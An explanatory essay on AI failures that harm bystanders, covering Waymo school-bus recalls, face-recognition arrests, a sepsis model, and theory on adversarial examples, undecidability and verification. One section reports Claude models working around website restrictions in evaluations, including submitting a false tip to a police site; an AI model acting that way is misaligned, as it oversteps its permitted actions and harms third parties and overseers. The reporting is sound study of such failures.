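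Waymo's cars have had a more persistent problem with school buses. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop while a school bus flashes its red lights and holds out a stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus but then drove on too early. Michigan Public (2025) reported that one car in Austin, Texas, passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

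Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed on 10 December 2025 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Its cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and it put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped.

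The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. When Waymo filed the recall, all 3,067 vehicles it covered already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

For those few weeks the cars had a blind spot, assuming a trained network made the predictions. That is usual, but Waymo did not say whether it was the case here. Neither the feature nor the new prediction method would necessarily have looked dangerous on its own. An update introduced the fault, so the miles that earlier versions had driven past school buses could not have revealed it.

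Events after the fix are harder to classify. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around buses, but that the school district counted five more incidents in November, after the update. On 24 November an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether a recall would follow (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

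NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Stopping to request help was a fairly good response by the software, and this kind of abstention is supposed to catch blind spots, but the human assistant answered incorrectly. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a further case on 25 March.

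On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's software fix for school bus violations was adequate. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report that also lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

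Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks of school before 17 November 2025, and roughly 39 more weeks of school passed before the query opened. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period and the rate stayed the same, about four-fifths of them would have come after the fix. If the share was instead 60 percent, the rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change. Waymo's reply is also limited, because a citation depends on somebody catching the car, and schools were closed for much of the summer. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and the cause of the later incidents is unresolved.

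On 30 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for two other faults. Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In the second fault, as in the one with the buses, the car stops correctly and then sets off too soon, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

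In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour near a school in Santa Monica braked but still hit a student, who had minor injuries, according to the NTSB. The student, the only child known to have been hit in this period, was not getting off a bus. Both federal agencies opened investigations, and a blind spot is only one possible explanation.

### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

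These cases should be considered alongside the totals, which favour Waymo. The table compares three counts of crashes with pedestrians or cyclists. The first two cover crashes that caused an injury, and the third covers crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

| Source | Driverless miles | Pedestrian crashes | Cyclist crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 7, against 93 expected from human drivers | 9, against 65 expected |
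| Waymo, summary of an earlier study | 56.7 million | 92% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | 1, against about 4 expected | 3, against about 2.5 expected |

Waymo's own researchers published the earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in a peer-reviewed journal. Teoh and colleagues are independent of the company, but they have too little data to support a conclusion about pedestrians or cyclists. The plausible range for pedestrians runs from 97 percent fewer crashes than human drivers to 69 percent more, and for cyclists from 62 percent fewer to almost four times as many.

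The two analyses also use very different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 crashes over 271.3 million miles, or 0.34 per million miles, while the independent study uses a rate of 0.08. Much of the gap is probably justified by two adjustments that Waymo makes. It weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense, and it adds an allowance for injuries not reported to the police. The independent study makes neither adjustment.

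As a check, we can apply the lower human rate to Waymo's full mileage, which gives about 23 expected pedestrian crashes and 14 expected cyclist crashes. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes are still clearly fewer than expected, but the difference between its nine cyclist crashes and the expected 14 could be chance. This is a harsh test because the lower rate is probably too low for the streets Waymo uses, but it suggests that the pedestrian result is more reliable than the cyclist result.

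Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for the general driving population, and property damage claims were 88 percent lower. The reductions were 90 and 86 percent when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo took part in this study too.

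Comparisons of overall injuries between driverless and human-driven cars are skewed because some driverless taxis have nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 percent of driverless crashes in the federal records involved an unoccupied car, and that this accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars. The pedestrian figures avoid this problem because a person on a crossing is equally exposed whether or not the car has a passenger.

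A system can also reduce total injuries while creating a new danger for a particular group. If Waymo's figures are right, dozens of pedestrians avoided injury, though nobody can identify them. That benefit did not protect the children in Austin, who were exposed to a mistake that a careful human driver would not have made. The comparison covers only Waymo, on roads it mapped in advance, so the favourable figures cannot be applied to Cruise.

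### False accusation and armed police

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. Face-recognition software had linked his driving-licence photograph to a still from a shop's security video of the theft of $3,800 worth of watches in 2018. The police had also shown six photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams but had seen the theft only on video. Hill (2020) reported the case in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*.

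Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and ranks the photographs in a database by how similar their numbers are. It returns the closest matches whether or not the culprit is in the database, which in this case held 49 million photographs. If the software mistook one person for another in only one comparison in a million, a search of that size would still turn up about 49 innocent people, some of whom would look very much like the culprit. A photo line-up is therefore a poor second check. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the witness was then asked, in effect, to judge the same resemblance.

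This was more a known risk than a blind spot. In December 2019, a few weeks before the arrest, NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, in which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. Many of them falsely matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces in one-to-one comparisons. Williams is Black, and the still was dim and grainy. Nobody can say whether the algorithm's racial disparity or the poor image produced the match, but both gave the police reason to distrust it.

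Face recognition has become much more accurate since then, but the same sequence led to an arrest in New York in 2025. Police there were looking for a man who had exposed himself to a woman. The software suggested Trevis Williams (no relation), and the woman picked his photograph from a line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case. This was mostly a failure of police work, because checking his height would have exposed the error.

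On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice with an empty bag of crisps. A gun-detection system from the company Omnilert, which analyses video from school cameras, raised an alert. School security staff reviewed the images, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal had not noticed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made Allen kneel and handcuffed him, and then found the bag.

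Omnilert said that its process had "functioned as intended", since the software is meant to flag possible weapons for people to verify. This defense has some merit, because even a very low error rate can produce false alerts every day. Suppose a school district has 7,000 cameras and the software examines one frame a second from each for ten hours a day, or 252 million frames in total. At one false alert per 100 million frames, the district would still get two or three a day, and almost all of its alerts would be false. Making the software less sensitive could also cause it to miss more guns. In January 2025, Omnilert's system did not detect the pistol with which a student killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. Officials there said the gun had not been visible enough to the cameras.

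The crisp bag may have exposed a blind spot, but a single false alert could also be a random error. To find out, somebody would need to show the detector many students holding crumpled, shiny bags and count the alerts, and no such test is public. The breakdown in communication is much better established, and it was what put the student in danger.

### Missed care

Unlike someone who is wrongfully arrested, a patient whose diagnosis is missed may not know about the harm, as the history of a warning system for sepsis suggests. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, built a model that gives each patient a regularly updated sepsis risk score, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

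Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of those patients, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and 88 percent of these were false alarms. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It flagged a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated in time in only 183 cases.

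The model was a form of logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method than deep learning, so its failure is not direct evidence about neural networks. It otherwise fits the definition closely, because it was wrong about a large group of sick patients and the hospitals relying on it could not have learned this from the supplier's figures. The study did not establish how many patients were harmed, since doctors were also looking for sepsis themselves.

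Later research suggests that much of the model's apparent skill came from signs that doctors were already worried, a shortcut like the chest drains. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated the model on scores from different periods. With scores from the whole hospital stay, it reached an AUC of 0.87. This fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to guessing, with only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test when sepsis is suspected.

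Performance also varied across nine hospitals in one network, with AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 (Lyons et al., 2023). Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, so these results are a poor guide to the current version.

Even the original sepsis warning system may have helped when staff were ready to act on it. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland to care with or without its alerts, which went to doctors and pharmacists. The alerts cut the typical time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. This result is compatible with the Michigan findings, because a warning that arrives no earlier than a doctor's suspicion can still speed up treatment, but it does little for a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis.

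### Acts on strangers' computer systems

Language models working as agents can affect people who have never dealt with their developer, just by using a website. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and in the company's own work. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

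In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026).

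The website's owners were clearly third parties, because they had no contract with Anthropic and no reason to expect its software. The failure also went unnoticed for a while. It is less clear that it was a blind spot. Developers already test for models that get around restrictions, so the general tendency was no surprise. Anthropic did not know that its tests were reaching live sites in this way, which is a fault of containment and monitoring. It is still unclear whether a particular kind of task reliably triggers the behaviour.

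### The school in Minab

The public knows least about the deadliest case. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

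Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

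These explanations imply different kinds of failure. If the records still listed the building under an earlier use, the fault lay in the data, because even a flawless model would have made the same recommendation. If a model misread a current image, it may have a blind spot. If somebody raised a doubt and others overruled it, the failure was human, though the software may have made it easier. To tell these apart, investigators would need the date of the imagery, a log of what the system displayed and a record of what the reviewers did with it.

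The pace matters in all three cases. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams shared the work without a break, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. The number of teams is not public, and they may have prepared many of the targets well before the war, so this calculation shows only how little time there could be to check each one.

### What incident databases can show about frequency

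Cases like these end up in collections such as the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit group compiles largely from press reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. It is tempting to conclude that AI became more dangerous, but the count depends on several things at once:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share noticed × share reported

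If use of a system triples while the rate of harm per use halves, an incident database will show 50 percent more incidents. More press interest would also raise the count, even if the amount of harm stayed the same. Most incident databases do not record the number of uses, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) counted eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. Eight is a minimum, because police do not always tell suspects that they used the software, and people who never learn of the search cannot complain about it. Nobody has a national count of searches either, so the rate of wrongful arrests per search is unknown.

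Statisticians sometimes estimate how many incidents went unrecorded by comparing two lists. If one list has 40 incidents, another has 30 and 20 appear on both, then the second list includes half of the first. If it includes half of all incidents, the true total is about 60. But this works only if incidents on the first list are as likely as any others to appear on the second. Two databases compiled from the same newspapers will overlap heavily, which makes the estimate too low.

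Robotaxi records are far better because US companies have had to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021, but the raw data are misleading. Jang removed duplicates and cases outside the study's scope, which reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 distinct crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22 percent of the crashes they examined were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, so a drop in filings after that date could come from the new rule alone.

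The companies also write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang found 512 crashes where a field on the form named a police agency, but in at least 237 of them the written account did not mention the police. In 20 of 112 crashes where an airbag deployed, the account left out the airbag. The companies' wording also affected the results of a language model that Jang used to read these accounts. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them.

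An incident database is much better at showing that something can happen than how often it does. One report is enough to establish that a car can drag a person it no longer detects, and two similar arrests five years apart suggest a pattern that police could look for. Cases that a system fails to flag hardly appear in the database at all. None of the 1,709 sepsis patients in Michigan whom the alarm missed were identified through news stories. Researchers found them by reviewing every admission, including the thousands in which nothing seemed to have gone wrong.

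## Are blind spots unavoidable?

Researchers identified the sepsis patients in Michigan whom the alarm had missed, but only afterwards. One argument holds that nobody can do better, and that some harm to bystanders is part of the price of deep learning. It has three steps:

1. Every system trained for an open world fails on some inputs.
2. Nobody can list those inputs in advance.
3. Some of the failures will therefore hurt third parties.

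An open world is a setting, such as a street, that keeps producing situations nobody has catalogued. Sagar and colleagues assert the first two steps almost word for word, writing that no dataset or model, whatever its size, can cover every real situation, and that nobody can know beforehand which factors will make a deep learning model fail. But they then present a program that searches for such factors and finds some, so the second step is not quite right as stated.

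Several theorems come close to proving the first step, but each depends on an assumption that many real systems do not meet. People still often treat the step as a mathematical fact.

### An average over all possible worlds

The best-known results on this question are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. They show that all learning algorithms do equally well on cases outside their training data when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*).

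Suppose a program trained on some scans must label three new ones as healthy or ill. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of correct labels. Whatever the program answers, it gets all three right in one set, two right in three sets, one right in three sets and none right in one set. If the eight sets are equally likely, it averages 1.5 out of 3, the same as tossing a coin. The training scans don't improve this average, because they are compatible with every set.

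The same reasoning applies to choosing between models. Developers normally test two models on held-out data and keep the better one. Wolpert points out that keeping the worse one would work just as well on average if all possible worlds were weighted equally. He does not recommend doing this. The equal weighting is a tool for proving other results and does not describe our world.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows how different our world is from that average. It measures the structure in a dataset by how much a computer can compress the data. Of all possible sequences of yes-or-no labels, fewer than one in 10²⁹ can be shortened by even 100 digits. Yet the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of many real datasets by large amounts, so those labels are almost certainly not random. The structure is also surprisingly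 general, since networks designed for photographs made useful predictions about subjects such as airline delays when the researchers rearranged the tables of data into pictures.

Wolpert replies to such arguments that knowing the world is not random does not tell us which algorithm suits it, and that anyone who prefers simple explanations has already assumed that simple problems are common. He is right, but every scientist who trusts a successful prediction makes a similar assumption.

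A second limitation matters more for blind spots. Goldblum and colleagues note that the theorems concern whole problems that a learner cannot master, not single inputs on which a good model fails. A network could do very well in our orderly world and still mistake white dogs for cats. The theorems do imply that no training method can guarantee success on unseen cases without assuming something about the world, but a system without that guarantee may still happen to be right.

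### Pictures that are almost the same

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wrote of "intrinsic blind spots" in neural networks. They took an image that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to its pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried, and people could hardly see it. One well-known network labelled a series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

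Random testing would almost never find these blind spots. In one small network that read handwritten digits, deliberately altering the pixels by an average of 0.065, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misread every image. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 made it misread only about 4 percent. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately, so the fault was not unique to one set of weights.

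*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) proves that under certain conditions no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. The simplest case treats every picture as a point on a sphere. On a globe, the southern hemisphere plus a band one-tenth of the radius wide covers 55 percent of the surface. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, one for each pixel of a very small picture, a hemisphere plus a band of the same relative width covers more than 99.5 percent. Nearly every point in the other hemisphere is therefore close to the boundary. A classical theorem in geometry extends this result to regions of any shape that fill at least half the sphere.

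Now suppose a classifier gives the label "dog" to no more than half of the sphere. Take a random picture of a dog. The chance that the classifier gets it wrong, or would give a different label to some point within a distance ε of it, is at least

1 − 0.63 × V × e^(−(n − 1)ε² / 2)

Here n is the number of dimensions, and V measures how tightly pictures of dogs cluster, with V = 1 meaning they are spread evenly over the sphere. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and V = 1, the chance is at least 99.6 percent. If V is 1,000, the formula gives a negative number at ε = 0.1 and so guarantees nothing, but at ε = 0.2 it guarantees a chance of more than 99.99 percent.

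Real photographs cluster far more tightly than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to match, and nobody knows the value of V for them. Shafahi and colleagues compared handwritten digits with small colour photographs of objects. Both contained about 3,100 numbers per image, but the photographs were much easier to disguise, so the variety of the images seems to matter more than their size. The researchers call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's abilities and how one measures a small change.

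According to *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), many related proofs assume a classifier that already makes some ordinary errors, while a few newer ones cover even a classifier that makes none. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for a common type of image network, but with random weights instead of trained ones.

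Shafahi and colleagues also assume that the classifier has to label every point. If it can answer "don't know" over most of the space, the guarantee no longer holds, though an attacker could then disable the classifier by pushing pictures into that region.

These theorems show only that a misclassified picture exists close to a normal one, not that a camera will ever record it. This is their main weakness for judging the risk to bystanders. They are important for security because an attacker could construct such a picture, but a pedestrian in ordinary traffic is at more risk from scenes that occur naturally, such as a person pushing a bicycle at night.

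### Questions that no program can answer

Other writers appeal to undecidability, the fact that no computer program can answer certain questions in every case. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasoning. Suppose somebody built a checker that could decide whether any given program would ever produce an unacceptable output. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no checker can be right about all programs.

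As Melo and colleagues explain, a typical image classifier is a much simpler case because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, then stops, and it accepts only finitely many inputs. One could in principle test every input, but even a 28-by-28 image whose pixels are each black or white has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many to test in practice.

Cleverer methods avoid trying every input, but the problem is still hard. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is NP-complete even for some networks with a single layer. Roughly, this means that anyone shown a failing input can confirm it quickly, but nobody knows a method that always quickly finds one or shows that none exists.

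The problem is harder for networks that run repeatedly on their own output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies such networks with only four units per layer. They can imitate any computer program, one step at a time, so determining whether one will ever reach a bad state is as hard as determining this for any program.

| Limit on the number of repetitions | Difficulty of finding out whether a bad state is reachable |
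|---|---|
| A limit in proportion to the size of the problem | NP-complete |
| A limit that can be exponentially larger | Provably beyond any fast method in the worst case |
| No limit | Undecidable |

This matters for agents because an agent is typically a language model running in a loop. Melo and colleagues recommend a firm limit on the number of steps, which makes the question decidable again, though answering it may still be impractical.

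Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the most sweeping claim, proving that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property of a fully general system that rewrites its own code will survive the next rewrite. But Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, and that lasting certification is possible for narrow systems. A scan-reading network with frozen weights is fixed in this sense until its supplier updates it, and the updated version would need a new check.

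Undecidability also concerns what a checker can find out, and a program may be harmless even if nobody can prove it. These results therefore give little support to the claim that every system fails. They better support the claim that nobody can list the failures, mainly for systems that run without limit or change themselves.

### Why language models guess

For language models, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on errors by comparing two tasks, producing correct statements and judging whether a given statement is correct. Any language model can serve as a judge, because it assigns each statement a probability and one can count the likely ones as correct. If the model judges badly, it must also produce errors:

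error rate ≥ 2 × share of wrong judgements − (correct responses / wrong responses) − δ

For a question about somebody's birthday, the right date and "I don't know" both count as correct and the other 364 dates are wrong, so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, meaning how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. If δ is zero and the model misjudges 10 percent of statements, at least 19 percent of its answers will be wrong.

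Training a model to reproduce the statistics of text pushes its calibration error, δ, towards zero, so a base model has to make errors on facts it cannot tell from falsehoods. The conclusion of an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), likewise applies only to calibrated models. A system can avoid the errors by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe one that never states a falsehood because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

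Kalai and colleagues blame the guessing in finished products largely on how developers grade them. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is only 10 percent sure of an answer still gains, on average, by giving it. They propose stating a confidence threshold with each question and setting the penalty to match. For a threshold of 90 percent, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model is 80 percent sure, answering would score an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, so it should decline. At 95 percent, answering would score an average of half a point, so it should answer.

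*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models with moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

A model can avoid the limit by abstaining, but this is easier for a chatbot than for a car. A car travelling at 45 miles per hour has to do something, and stopping in the lane can cause a crash. Abstaining also depends on the model having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, but errors in blind spots tend to come with high confidence.

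The best argument for the first step is simpler than any of these theorems. A developer's limited data leave some questions open, and the system has to act anyway, so it will guess wrong on some of them. Such errors are very likely for a self-driving car in a city or a program that reads scans from many hospitals, but a system can avoid them if its task is small enough or it declines enough cases.

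### Strange errors

The philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs offer the fullest argument that nobody can anticipate such failures. They define a strange error as an answer that people would find radically wrong if they knew the truth, and that is triggered by something in the input they would not notice or would consider irrelevant to the task.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Roger looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes, and he is nearly always right. Once in a while he looks at a cube and calls it a hippopotamus. After one such answer we would doubt that Roger knows what a cube is, however good his score. They conclude that counting errors is not enough to decide how far to believe a machine. If a cancer specialist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a program in 990, we still need to know what kinds of errors the program made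 in the other ten. We seldom ask this about a specialist, because we know from our own experience the kinds of mistakes people make.

Deep learning systems can make strange errors even when no one is attacking them. ImageNet-A is a collection of ordinary, unaltered photographs that image classifiers get badly wrong. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine a program that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses and reports meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour because of some obscure pattern in the scan.

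They trace the problem to a difference in how people and machines judge similarity. To a person, a hippopotamus is much more like an elephant than a cube, so someone who misidentifies a hippopotamus will probably say "elephant" or "rhinoceros". A network learns its own arrangement of the categories, in which "hippopotamus" may come right after "cube". People therefore cannot guess what the wrong answer will be. They also cannot guess when it will come, because they would not notice the trigger.

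Humphreys suggested accepting a model only if no input can produce an answer more than a fixed distance from the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no amount of testing could confirm this. A developer can report that no worse answer has turned up so far, but the next input may produce one. The rule of three limits how often an unobserved error is likely to occur, but doesn't limit how bad it can be. A strict limit on how strange errors can be might also force a hospital to reject a more accurate program in favour of one whose errors look more familiar, and more patients could suffer.

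This is a strong argument against relying on samples, but it is weaker against other kinds of search, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function that people can analyse. Szegedy and colleagues routinely found triggers that no person would notice by using optimisation. Rathkopf and Heinrichs say that a good theory of which patterns mislead networks would let developers anticipate strange errors, but they do not think anyone has one yet.

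Many blind spots are ordinary errors. A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for a radical mistake, and a missed collapsed lung looks like any other missed diagnosis. Any radiologist can see the chest drain in a treated patient, so someone who asked in advance how treated patients differ from untreated ones could have listed it as something to check.

An absurd answer can also be easier to catch. A doctor who sees "hippopotamus" on a report will ignore it, while a mistaken "meningitis" might lead to the wrong treatment. But a car that acts on its own labels within a second leaves no time for a person to catch an absurd one.

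### Tests that share the designers' mistake

Tests can miss failures that are neither subtle nor strange. The sociologist John Downer defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because engineers held a false belief for good reasons. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, a large part of the roof of an old Boeing 737 tore off in flight near Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. The designers had believed that the frame would stop any tear in the aircraft's skin before it grew dangerous. Their tests of the structure did not reproduce the effects of this aircraft's years of short flights in salty air. The glue in its joints had failed, and many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up.

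The engineers chose their test conditions using the same beliefs that had guided the design, so passing the test could not reveal that those beliefs were wrong. Developers of deep learning systems do something similar when they test a system on data set aside from its training collection. In the pneumonia records, for example, the treatment decisions that led to the model's wrong answers would also have made those answers look correct in the test.

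Downer thinks that some epistemic accidents are inevitable, because any test depends on more assumptions than anyone can check. Epistemic accidents tend to recur until somebody corrects the mistaken belief behind them, unlike Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", which arise from the way parts of a complex system interact. They also reveal what the mistaken belief was, and engineers understood ageing aircraft much better after an accident in 1988.

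The second step should therefore be that nobody can know that a list of failures is complete. This is a weaker claim than that nobody can make a list. Developers can list hundreds of suspected failures, search for more and add to the list after every accident, and each one they deal with removes some danger.

### From an error to an injury

Even an unlisted failure does not have to hurt anyone. A person must be exposed to the error, and whatever might have stopped it must fail:

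expected injuries = uses × share of uses in the blind spot × chance that an error there endangers somebody × chance that no barrier stops it

The program described earlier always misreads a kind of scan that makes up one in 100,000, so it makes about 100 errors in ten million scans. If 30 percent of those errors would change a patient's treatment for the worse, and a radiologist who reads each scan separately catches 80 percent of the errors, we would expect 100 × 0.3 × 0.2, or six, injured patients. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − e⁻⁶, or 99.8 percent. A clinic that uses the program on only 10,000 scans would expect 0.006 injuries, and its chance of causing at least one is 0.6 percent.

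The third step is therefore mostly about scale. A harm that is unlikely at any one hospital becomes nearly certain across a whole country, unless one of the factors is zero or extremely small. Operators can sometimes achieve this, for example by keeping a robot arm behind a locked fence so that its blind spots can't injure a passer-by.

The estimate depends on how independent the radiologist's judgment is of the program's. If the radiologist sees the program's answer first and then catches only 40 percent of its errors, the expected number of injuries rises from six to 18. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggested rating was wrong.

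### What a proof can cover

Formal verification offers a more direct reply to the argument. It means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range, instead of testing a sample. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, includes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers, a and b, and computes

0.24 × r(0.33a + 0.2b) + 0.84 × r(−0.1a + 1.13b) + 0.97 × r(1.03a − 1.03b) + 0.07

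where r(x) means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Bollig tries three pairs of numbers and remarks that it is not clear what the network computes. On those pairs it seems to return the larger number, with a small error. The last two rows of the table are further pairs worked out from the same formula.

| a | b | Larger number | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9.03 |
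| 4 | 93 | 93 | 92.79 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 107.90 |
| −100 | −50 | −50 | 0.07 |

If the network is meant to find the larger of two numbers, it has two blind spots. When both numbers are negative and far enough from zero, its output is far from correct. When a is positive and more than about 12 times b, its output is too large, because the second of its three units outputs zero. Someone who tested the network only on pairs of similar size would miss this second error.

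We can also use the formula to prove that the network's largest error is 0.69 when both numbers lie between 10 and 100. In that range, a is never more than ten times b, so the second unit always stays active and the network is linear on either side of a = b. The proof covers every pair in the range, including fractions nobody will ever test. A developer who can keep inputs within the range need not worry about the blind spots outside it, which is the main advantage of a narrow domain.

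Proofs about image networks usually concern robustness. A developer takes one photograph of a dog, lets each pixel vary by a small amount, and uses a verification program to check whether any picture in that range gets a different label. If none does, the range contains no adversarial examples. But the proof does not cover pictures outside the range, such as the same dog seen from behind. It also does not show that the label is correct. If the network labels a white dog as a cat, the proof shows only that every picture in the range gets the same wrong label. Large networks are also much harder to verify than small ones, since they can have many millions of weights.

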